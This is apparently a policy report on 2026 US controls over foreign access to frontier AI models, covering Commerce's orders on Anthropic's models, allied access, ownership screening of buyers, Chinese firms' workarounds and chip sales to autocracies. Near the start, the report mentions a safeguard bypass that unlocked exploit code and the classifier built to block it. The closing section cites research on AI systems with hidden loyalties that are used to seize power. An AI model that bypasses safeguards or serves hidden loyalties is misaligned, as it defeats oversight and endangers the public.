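Lutnick's letter, which cut off every foreign user of two models, also went through less review than an ordinary licence application for one shipment of chips. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that letters of this kind do not need their formal approval.

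### How the controls ended

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the annex "at any time". The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place.

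*US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The administration did not reveal how it vetted them, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). An organisation left off the list could not have known what it needed to change.

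Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before.

Anthropic also promised the US government that it would give designated agencies earlier access to models with important new national security capabilities, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These promises gave US officials much of what they had sought through the voluntary executive order, but they don't give allied governments the same early access.

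### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without a public order. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of "trusted partners", whose identities it had shared with the government. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the government had approved these partners. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

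Such a request is even harder for a foreign buyer to contest than a letter. It cites no regulation, so the buyer has nothing to challenge in court, and the developer can describe the delay as its own decision. Developers still take the request seriously because of what happened to Anthropic. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that developers now know BIS can restrict their models if they bypass the executive order's procedure.

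### What it meant for allies

The June controls did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. In mid-June, a German ministry could have ordered Nvidia's best chips without BIS objecting, but it could not have used Fable 5. Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* that Canada's government had received access to Mythos only days before the order.

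Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the European Union as losing access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. The EU's cybersecurity agency had not yet begun using the model, so the EU lost an offer of access rather than a tool already in use.

Britain reportedly asked for an exemption, but Miller (2026) wrote in *Keir Starmer's Push for UK Access to Advanced AI Models* that US officials turned the prime minister down. If so, Britain's close intelligence ties and respected testing institute were not enough to get an exception while the controls lasted.

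The G7 summit at Evian, France, took place while the models were offline. According to Chatham House, governments tried to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. RUSI reported that European leaders met President Trump and the heads of several developers but did not discuss the order, and that the meeting was inconclusive. Nine days after the summit, Lutnick approved a group of trusted partners, all of them American.

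Joining an American supply-chain group did not help either. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure critical minerals and AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting their access to models. Members commit to cooperating on the inputs to AI but gain no right to use the resulting models. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from that, but the reasoning is plausible for any government that has just lost a supplier overnight.

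Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the dispute continued at NATO's July summit in Ankara, mostly outside the formal sessions. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. Negotiating with governments makes sense, since Anthropic could not have kept any promise to a foreign customer in June. But a guarantee would be worth little if the US government could suspend it for national security reasons, and it is hard to imagine the US government signing one that it could not suspend.

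### Who has access in December 2026

Anthropic released its newest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, in November. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers the model to "vetted organizations" working in cyberdefence and the life sciences, through two verification programmes that it runs and for which it decides who gets in. Anthropic does not mention any US government approval for the model, although Commerce kept the power to withdraw access when it lifted the June controls.

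The published criteria describe organisations and their work, and do not rank countries as allies. For its June expansion, Anthropic looked for members whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each member also had to meet security requirements. The programme for security teams now has three tiers of access, and organisations with API or enterprise accounts can apply for any of them. A government agency can therefore find out how to apply, but not what would lead US officials to object.

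No public list of foreign users exists. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in June that Australian organisations had joined Glasswing but would not name them, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*. Public bodies known to have received some version of Mythos include Canada's government, Britain's AISI and the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI's own programme already covered thousands of vetted defenders in April.

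Access to one version does not guarantee access to the next. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations had it, according to The Next Web's summary of a *Financial Times* report. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism. Anthropic did not explain the decision publicly, and AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, so this may have been a one-off decision rather than a policy. No export control was in force at the time, which shows that a developer can exclude an ally without being ordered to.

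### The security case and the objections

The government and Anthropic agree that some models are too dangerous to give to everyone. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The government and Anthropic disagree about who should decide on access and whether nationality is a sensible test.

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. One told Axios that access should stay closed until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, because software everywhere has the same flaws, and whoever finds them first can fix or exploit them. But allies also need time with the models to repair their software, since their hospitals and power grids run much of the same code.

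The case for controlling Fable 5 depended on how much Amazon's technique had unlocked. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did such work. Anthropic, however, found in its own tests that eight other models could produce the same exploit code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes its finding easier to check than an unpublished government assessment. If the finding is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did little to keep this particular ability from China.

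Officials could not have known all this on the first day, and a bypass that unlocks a harmless task might later unlock a dangerous one. That justifies suspending the model while engineers investigate, but not a rule based on citizenship, because Amazon's technique would work equally well for an American criminal.

Chatham House mainly objects that the policy is unpredictable. Within three weeks the government banned foreign access, approved a list of American users and then lifted the controls. Chatham House also argues that restricting access just before release does nothing to slow the development of more capable models, and that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone needs in a crisis. The argument about safety institutes is stronger, because AISI's results are among the best public evidence of what Mythos can do, whereas slowing development was never the stated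 purpose of the June order.

RUSI accepts that tiers of access can be sensible, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. In June the Commerce Secretary set them without published criteria, and excluded organisations could do very little in response. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the European Commission's AI Office published legal powers to demand access to models and evaluate them. It also warns that excluded countries may turn to open models, many of them Chinese, which would defeat one of Washington's aims.

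Members of Congress raised similar complaints. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A published rule might well be slower and give adversaries something to work around, but the government could still publish the factors it considers when reviewing an allied public agency without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses.

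### One agency from April to December

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a good test case for how the system works for an ally, because it is a public body with a defensive job and no commercial interest.

| Date in 2026 | What ENISA could use |
|---|---|
| April and May | No version of Mythos |
| Early June | Still no Mythos, though Anthropic had offered it |
| 12 to 30 June | No Mythos, and Anthropic needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 |
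| Early July | No Mythos, though the European Commission had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| By early September | OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| From 10 September | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra as well, but not Mythos 5.1 |
| Early December | The September models, as far as is publicly known |

Anthropic made its offer after meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU still had to set up a secure way to use the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that the two sides were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems. An agency that uses a model to look for security flaws in European networks may reveal those flaws to the company running the model.

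The June order interrupted these talks but accounts for only part of the delay. Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5, which was not yet public when Anthropic made the offer, but not the older Mythos Preview. ENISA waited another ten weeks after Commerce lifted the controls.

The AI Act's obligations for the most capable models became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission had already indicated it would use its new powers to get access if necessary. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reported that ENISA received the model on 10 September. The Commission has not said whether its threat helped secure access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By contrast, ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which configuration of Mythos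 5 ENISA was testing, so the model's safeguards may have blocked some of the agency's intended work.

Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time ENISA received Mythos 5, and it released Mythos 5.2 in November. ENISA can apply for both newer models through the programme for security teams. Anthropic's default terms for Mythos models let it keep customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which bears directly on the EU's concerns in June. If Commerce imposed another licence requirement while ENISA was applying, the EU could demand access that US law barred Anthropic from giving.

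## Screening out buyers controlled by adversary states

A buyer in an acceptable country may be controlled from an unacceptable one. For example, a Singapore company can belong to a group in Beijing, and the contractor that runs a ministry's data centre can have Chinese shareholders. Sellers and the US government use three tests to look for such buyers. Developers check where the customer is (the location test), and Anthropic also checks who owns it (the ownership test). For chips, BIS requires exporters to find out where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters (the headquarters test).

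These tests suit companies better than governments because a ministry has no owners. When the buyer is a government, they matter mostly for the firms connected to it, such as a state-owned company with foreign investors or the operator of the servers.

### The location test

Each developer lists the countries where it offers its service, and everywhere else is an unsupported region. The table compares OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* and Google's list for its Gemini API, both as of June 2026, with Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* as of April.

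| Country or territory | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia, Syria | No | No | No |
| Venezuela | No | Yes | No |
| Afghanistan, Myanmar | Yes | No | No |
| Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Mali, Nicaragua, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Yemen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, UAE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

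All three developers support every Arab autocracy that works closely with the United States. The closest case to an exception is Ethiopia, an occasional US security partner that Anthropic leaves out. All three also support Vietnam and Laos, which are one-party states, and Turkmenistan, one of the world's most closed dictatorships. OpenAI and Anthropic leave out Kosovo, a democracy friendly to the United States, without giving a reason on their lists.

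Anthropic's longer set of exclusions overlaps with US arms embargoes. A State Department table published in the Federal Register in November 2025 includes Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea and Ethiopia, none of which Anthropic supports. But the table also includes Haiti, Iraq and Lebanon, which all three developers support. Anthropic attributes its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks", which could cover an embargo, a war or a hostile government.

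The location test is easy to apply, but it is also easy to pass. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a customer who connects from an unsupported country risks suspension, and OpenAI blocks anyone who uses a payment method from outside its supported countries. As of December 2026, the policy has no ownership condition, so a Chinese group's Singapore office with a Singaporean bank card would meet it. Google's country list also doesn't fully settle who gets access, because Google tells people in other countries to try the Gemini API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform.

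### The ownership test

Anthropic added its ownership test on 4 September 2025, after finding that companies from China and other unsupported regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the rule bars any organisation whose ownership structure subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever it operates, including those more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. The rule also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*.

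The word "includes" lets Anthropic refuse a buyer below the 50 percent threshold if it thinks someone in an unsupported region controls the buyer. Anthropic may need that flexibility for state buyers, because the 50 percent clause mentions only companies as owners. If a foreign finance ministry held the shares directly, Anthropic would have to rely on the broader wording about control.

The rule applies to every region that Anthropic does not support, although most coverage described it as a ban on Chinese firms or on firms from countries that the United States treats as adversaries. It covers a Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian bank, for example, but not a Kenyan subsidiary of a Saudi state fund.

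Anthropic's main reason was that the law may require companies controlled by governments like China's to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. Their staff abroad would find it hard to refuse, whatever they personally wanted. Anthropic also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude to build products for hostile militaries. It had a partly commercial worry too, that they would distil Claude to improve their own models and compete with American and allied companies.

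An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder reported that the executive also expected to lose some business to competitors. The revenue figure is Anthropic's own forecast, and the company has little reason to understate its sacrifice. The loss to competitors is plausible. A commentator in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called the rule the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company, so customers whom Anthropic turned away could buy elsewhere.

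The Decoder doubted that the rule would hurt China much, because Chinese companies already had capable models of their own, such as Qwen and DeepSeek. But some of those companies later went to trouble to keep using Claude, which suggests that they still valued it highly.

### The headquarters test

BIS's licence requirement for companies with a parent in Macau or a D:5 country sets no ownership percentage. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, the regulation as it stood in May 2026 imposed strict liability, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing who the parent was. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to look into a customer's ownership before shipping servers.

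Group D:5 is an imperfect list of adversaries. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) explains that BIS takes the group from the State Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and that the State Department's version prevails if the two differ. In November 2025 that list included Iraq, a US partner, so the London branch of an Iraqi state bank would need a licence for AI servers that its British neighbours could buy without one.

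The list also changes with diplomacy. The United States lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, and BIS removed the country from D:5 in February 2026, according to the Federal Register. The official reasons included Cambodia's "renewed engagement with the United States on defense cooperation", as the law firm Thompson Hine noted. After the change, a Cambodian company's subsidiary in Singapore no longer failed the headquarters test, although its owners were the same. The State Department revised its country provisions again in September 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, so an exporter needs to check the list in force on the day of shipment.

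### One firm under the three tests

Suppose a Singapore firm has a contract to run AI services for a government and wants Claude accounts and Nvidia servers. A Chinese group owns 40 percent of the firm directly, and 60 percent of a holding company that owns another 15 percent. Unconnected Singaporean investors own the rest of the firm.

There are two common ways to work out how much of the firm the Chinese group owns. One is to multiply the stakes along each chain and add the results:

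40% + (60% × 15%) = 49%

This gives the group's share of the firm's profits, if every company passes its profits on. The other is to count a stake in full whenever the group controls the company that holds it:

40% + 15% = 55%

This gives the share of votes the group can direct, because a 60 percent stake in the holding company normally lets the group decide how that company votes.

| Test | Result for the Singapore firm |
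|---|---|
| Location | Passes with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all support Singapore |
| Ownership, multiplying stakes | 49 percent, just under Anthropic's threshold |
| Ownership, adding controlled stakes | 55 percent, over the threshold |
| Headquarters | Needs a licence for the servers if the Chinese group is its ultimate parent, whatever the percentages |

Anthropic's notice gives no formula for calculating indirect ownership. Adding up controlled stakes fits the rule's purpose better, since the concern is who can give the firm orders. Even if the ownership figure came to 49 percent, Anthropic could refuse the firm under the notice's general wording about control.

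The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, uses a version of the adding method. A stake held through another company counts in full if blocked persons own at least 50 percent of that company, and otherwise does not count. In OFAC's example, a blocked person owns half of company A, which owns half of company B. OFAC treats B as blocked, although multiplying the stakes would give the person only 25 percent of B. *OFAC Calculation Indirect Ownership 50 Rule*, a guide for people who screen customers, calls this method "extremely idiosyncratic".

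Neither multiplying stakes nor OFAC's method is always stricter. If a Chinese group owns 51 percent of a company that owns 51 percent of a second, which in turn owns 51 percent of a third, the group controls the third company. Multiplication gives it a stake of only 13 percent, so relying on that method could miss the connection. If the group instead owns 10 percent of a firm directly and 45 percent of a holding company that owns the other 90 percent, multiplication gives it 50.5 percent, but OFAC's method counts only the direct 10 percent.

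The headquarters test depends on judging which company is the parent. With 55 percent of the votes, the Chinese group looks like the Singapore firm's parent, and a careful exporter would apply for a licence. But if two unrelated Chinese companies each held 30 percent, the firm might have no single parent. It could then pass the headquarters test and still fail Anthropic's, because Chinese companies would together own 60 percent.

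BIS has also written a percentage test, but it isn't in force. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended export restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, in total, by parties on two BIS blacklists, the Entity List and the Military End-User List. BIS modelled it on OFAC's rule, according to Thompson Hine, and suspended it that November as part of an arrangement with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, it will affect the Singapore firm only if the Chinese group or another of its owners is on one of the lists. Cloud hosting for companies the rule covers might then need a licence too, according to the National Law Review.

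### Tracing the owners

To apply any test beyond location, a reviewer has to trace who owns the buyer. The reviewer usually starts with the company register of the country where the buyer is incorporated, which may name the shareholders. If a shareholder is itself a company, the reviewer looks up its shareholders too, and continues until every chain ends in a person, a government or a company whose shares are widely held. The reviewer then adds up the stakes that each owner controls and finds out who can appoint the directors, since voting rights don't always match shares.

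Some registers don't name shareholders, and a named shareholder may be holding the shares for someone else. The reviewer then depends on the buyer's own declaration or on commercial databases. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* reports that BIS has pointed exporters to private screening services, which it thinks "may assist in compliance". Two databases may agree only because they copied the same register, so a match between them is not necessarily independent confirmation.

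Ownership can also change after the seller has approved the buyer. A Gulf operator with no Chinese shareholders in January might sell a stake to a Chinese investor in June, and the seller will miss the change unless it repeats its ownership search or the contract requires the operator to report the sale.

A ministry has no shareholders to trace, so the reviewer has to look at who will own the data center, operate the servers and employ the engineers, and who else will rent capacity there. Each of those companies needs its own search.

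### How Chinese companies kept using Claude

Ten months after Anthropic introduced its ownership test, the *Financial Times* described several ways Chinese companies were getting around it. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), these practices broke Anthropic's terms of service but not US or Chinese law. Anthropic could close the accounts, but the companies faced no legal penalty. The report relied on unnamed sources, though its details are specific.

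The simplest route was to use a subsidiary. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through its intranet, which it had connected to its Singapore entity. The location test could not catch these accounts because they belonged to a customer in a supported country, but a search of the Singapore entity's owners should have. Anthropic has begun to look for other signs, such as the time zone on a user's computer. This is weak evidence here because Singapore and Beijing keep the same time. The check helps only if Anthropic can see which city the user has selected, and the user can change that.

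In 2026, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began reimbursing engineers who bought personal subscriptions, rather than supplying accounts itself. The engineers connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. An ownership test doesn't help here because the customer is an individual. The clearest evidence is in ByteDance's expense records, which Anthropic can't see.

Resellers also make screening harder. Services known as "transfer stations" pass requests from people in China through Claude accounts abroad, and Anthropic has been trying to shut them down. A developer might spot a reseller when a single account sends far more requests than one person could, at all hours and on unrelated subjects. The reseller can make this harder to notice by spreading the traffic over many accounts.

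Some companies accessed Claude through foreign subsidiaries that rented it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In such cases, the cloud company deals with the customer and holds the billing records, so the developer depends on the cloud company to notice that a customer has a Chinese parent company.

In June 2026, Anthropic also accused entities affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba of a huge distillation campaign, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Commentators had named Alibaba as a likely target of the ownership test when Anthropic announced it. If the accusation is right, the rule did not keep Alibaba's affiliates from using the models during its first nine months.

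### The gap in the chip rules

The headquarters test's larger failure began with a drafting problem. BIS introduced the test in November 2023 for all advanced computing items. In January 2025 the diffusion rule moved the part that covered the most powerful chips into the same paragraph as its new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which left exporters unsure whether the older headquarters test still applied.

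The part that covered less powerful chips had stayed in place. Exporters who read the announcement broadly therefore concluded that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy those chips but not to buy the most powerful ones.

Chinese-owned subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia bought servers with Nvidia's high-end chips, according to Asia Times. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said that a gap in US export rules had let such companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. Newswav's *US govt plugs gap in advanced chip exports to Chinese entities* reported that one person with knowledge of the supply chain had told Reuters the total could be hundreds of thousands of chips. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats that figure but credits it to the *South China Morning Post*.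 The figure seems to come from a single anonymous source, so it is a rough guess. But even 100,000 chips would be twice the number of H100s that the diffusion rule would have allowed a typical middle-tier country over three years.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published guidance stating that the headquarters test had applied all along. Newspapers mostly reported this as the closing of a loophole, but if BIS is right, the sales to those subsidiaries already needed licences, and an exporter who misread the announcement in good faith could still be liable. A law firm's note on Mondaq advised companies that had taken the broad reading to re-examine their recent sales. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the most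 powerful chips.

BIS was more lenient about chips already in place. Genuine data-centre operators could keep using them, including those bought during the year of failed screening. The EAR normally forbid anyone to deal in goods they know were exported illegally, but Hogan Lovells understands the guidance to mean that operators would not break that rule by continuing to use the chips. BIS gave no such assurance to the exporters who had sold them.

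The guidance did not cover renting, so a Chinese company that could no longer buy chips in Malaysia could still rent time on chips that a Malaysian company owned. BIS addressed this in November 2026 with its limit on remote access, but a Chinese company could apparently still stay under the limit by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. Each operator would see only its own share, so BIS or a chip maker would have to compare the operators' records to detect the pattern.

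### Influence without a majority

An owner with less than half the shares can still run a company. Suppose the Chinese group in the Singapore example sells its holding company and keeps its direct 40 percent. Both ways of counting now give 40 percent, well under the threshold. But if thousands of small investors own the rest and few of them vote, the group may still win every important vote. It might also have an agreement that lets it appoint the chief executive, or be the firm's main lender and able to demand repayment.

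Company registers show little about control without majority ownership. To detect it, a reviewer would need to see shareholder agreements, loan contracts, and a list of the directors' other jobs. BIS's November rule helps a little, because the ownership checks it requires of partners cover small stakes too. But those checks don't cover a company that has no Chinese shareholders and depends on a Chinese supplier or lender. The main American worry about G42 was its close ties to China, even though it was not Chinese-owned.

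Governments can be dependent in the same way. A finance ministry may owe Beijing a large part of its foreign debt, run its offices on Chinese-built networks and send its officials to China for training. The ministry still passes all three tests if its country is a supported region and outside D:5. For a particular purchase, it matters more whether Chinese equipment connects to the servers, whether a Chinese company maintains them, and whether the ministry has agreed to share data with Chinese agencies. A seller can ask about all of these before signing, but none of the three tests requires it to.

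## Whether a buyer's form of government should count

An absolute monarchy can pass every check described so far if it is on good terms with Washington and its contractors have no Chinese parent company. The reasons BIS gave for easing exports to the UAE had nothing to do with democracy. The seller therefore has to decide for itself whether a buyer's form of government should matter.

The hard cases are autocracies friendly to the United States, above all the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Supporters of sales argue that China would supply these governments anyway, that dependence on American technology gives the United States leverage, that Gulf money and energy help build more compute, and that ordinary people benefit. Opponents reply that AI makes repression easier and rulers harder to remove, that a large data centre gives its host leverage too, and that each sale makes the next harder to refuse.

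### China as an alternative supplier

The Trump administration relies on the argument that a government refused American AI will buy from China instead. Its export programme aims to reduce the world's dependence on AI from adversaries, and OpenAI makes a similar case when it offers governments "democratic AI". If they are right, refusing a sale loses an American company money without protecting anyone. But the argument assumes that China has enough chips to sell.

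There seems to be no public figure for how many AI chips China can spare for export, so the best guide is what Huawei, its leading AI chip maker, has offered foreign governments. Stan reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (2026) that Huawei offered the Egyptian government 2,008 Ascend chips in August 2026. Of these, 1,408 were top-end chips for training models, and the other 600, for running models, could be the same chips or an older type. Together they would have roughly the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. The one-gigawatt site planned for Abu Dhabi can hold several hundred thousand chips, so Huawei's offer is roughly a thousandth of what American companies could supply there.

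Even that would have been Huawei's first confirmed deal to sell Ascend chips abroad, after more than a year of trying. In 2025 it offered roughly 2,000 processors to potential customers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf. It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough of the better one, the 910C. US restrictions on chipmaking tools have kept its output low for years.

Malaysia has also considered buying Huawei's chips. Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was leaning towards the 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million. As of early September, no deal had been signed and the number of chips was unclear. Huawei's newer 950 line was still in limited production. The purchase would also be legally risky, because the Trump administration warned in 2025 that using the 910C anywhere could violate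 US export rules.

Huawei's reach is growing, though. Foreign customers have been able to rent clusters of its Ascend 950 chips since 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Renting spares a government from importing chips, but the service presumably draws on the same limited production. Huawei plans to sell a further generation, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Its target markets also include democracies. It reportedly plans a launch in South Korea in late 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*) and is reportedly considering Latin America, which is mostly democratic (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

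For the moment, China could not replace a large American data centre in the Gulf, but it could replace smaller systems. A government with a modest number of chips can run a capable open model from China, and Chinese companies have sold facial-recognition systems all over the world. The argument that China will sell instead is therefore much stronger for an ordinary account or a police camera system than for the biggest deals, where it is weak but sellers have most reason to use it. That may change if Huawei's output rises, so a seller in 2028 would need newer figures than those from 2026.

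The US government can sometimes attach conditions to a sale instead of selling freely or giving up the market. When Huawei bid in Egypt, an autocracy, the State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. That offer could have included conditions on who would use the data centre. But officials wanted it ready before China's president arrived in Cairo the following week, and competing in a hurry makes such conditions harder to insist on.

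### Leverage on both sides

A government that wants the next generation of American chips has reason to stay on good terms with Washington. G42 has the same incentive while its approval is temporary. This leverage could in principle restrain repression as well as chip diversion, but only if someone uses it for that purpose. In its reasons for favouring the UAE, BIS indicates that the country could lose its status by helping China get chips, but does not suggest that jailing critics could have the same effect.

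Dependence also encourages buyers to look for other suppliers. After the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026, even allied governments had reason to want an alternative. A threat to withhold technology works best if the United States seldom carries it out and the buyer knows exactly what would trigger it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei warns that non-democratic governments hosting large data centres could in principle expropriate them and use the AI inside for their own ends. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which offers its models in all six Gulf monarchies. The essay ranks these governments third among four groups that might misuse powerful AI to seize or hold power, after the Chinese Communist Party and democracies that are competitive in AI, and ahead of AI companies. Amodei considers them a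 much smaller risk than China because they don't develop frontier models and most are less repressive. The essay calls for a complete ban on selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, but its list of defences includes no such ban for other autocracies.

The danger of expropriation depends on what the host government would get. It would have the building and the chips, but it would have to run an open model unless it could also obtain usable weights for the developer's model. It would probably lose its supply of new chips, and its model would soon be out of date, so a ruler who expects AI to keep improving would give up a great deal by seizing the site. Seizure is more tempting if the models in the building are already good enough to secure the ruler's position, or if the United States has already stopped selling.

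A host is more likely to use milder options, such as delaying a power connection, refusing visas to engineers or holding up the permit for the next building. A developer that serves thousands of customers from one foreign site would feel the pressure quickly and might hesitate to enforce its terms against the host's police. Much depends on the site's share of the developer's total capacity. A company can leave a country that holds 2 percent of its computing power, but probably not one that holds 30 percent. The diffusion rule's 7 percent limit for American operators in any one middle-tier country reflected a similar concern.

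The worry that each sale makes the next harder to refuse follows partly from this. Once a campus is built, refusing to supply new chips leaves expensive buildings idle and offends a government that has invested heavily in the United States. Neighbouring governments will probably also ask for the same treatment. But Washington has shown it can reverse course. The November 2026 rule imposed new licence requirements on five countries, and the June order ended foreign access to two models within hours. The worry is more convincing for data centres than for accounts, because data centres take years to build and the seller cannot take them back.

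### Money, energy and ordinary users

BIS gave the UAE its new status partly because of Emirati investment in the United States. Gulf states can also offer land, capital and plentiful energy for data centres. If electricity limits AI computing, a site in Abu Dhabi adds capacity that would not otherwise exist, but if chips are the limit, it mostly takes processors that would have gone somewhere else. Amodei calls chips and the tools to make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. BIS seems to regard chips as scarce too, since its January 2026 policy on China requires that sales there take no factory capacity away from American buyers. If chips are the main limit, Gulf energy changes where the computing happens more than how much there is, although Gulf money may still help pay for more factories in the long run.

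Ordinary people can benefit from AI under any form of government. A Saudi student can use a model to learn chemistry, and Abu Dhabi's pilot for checking permits might save a food importer several days. Refusing to serve a whole country would deprive its people of these benefits because of rulers they did not choose. This is a reason to allow consumer accounts and civilian services, but it does little to justify a large data centre under state control, because Gulf residents can already use American models that run on servers elsewhere. A local data centre can offer faster answers and keep medical records in the country, but supporters of a sale would need to show that these gains are large enough to matter.

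### Ruling with fewer people

A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs police officers to carry out the order and clerks to process the arrests, and some of them may refuse. Amodei argues that this need for human cooperation limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, and that powerful AI would remove that limit. His examples of how AI could help a ruler include armed drones that need no soldiers and a system that reads a whole population's messages and lists everyone who disagrees with the government.

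*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, develops the same idea for seizures of power. It warns that leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need human supporters for a coup. Developers might also build systems with hidden loyalties. The report's online summary, *AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely plotters. It focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

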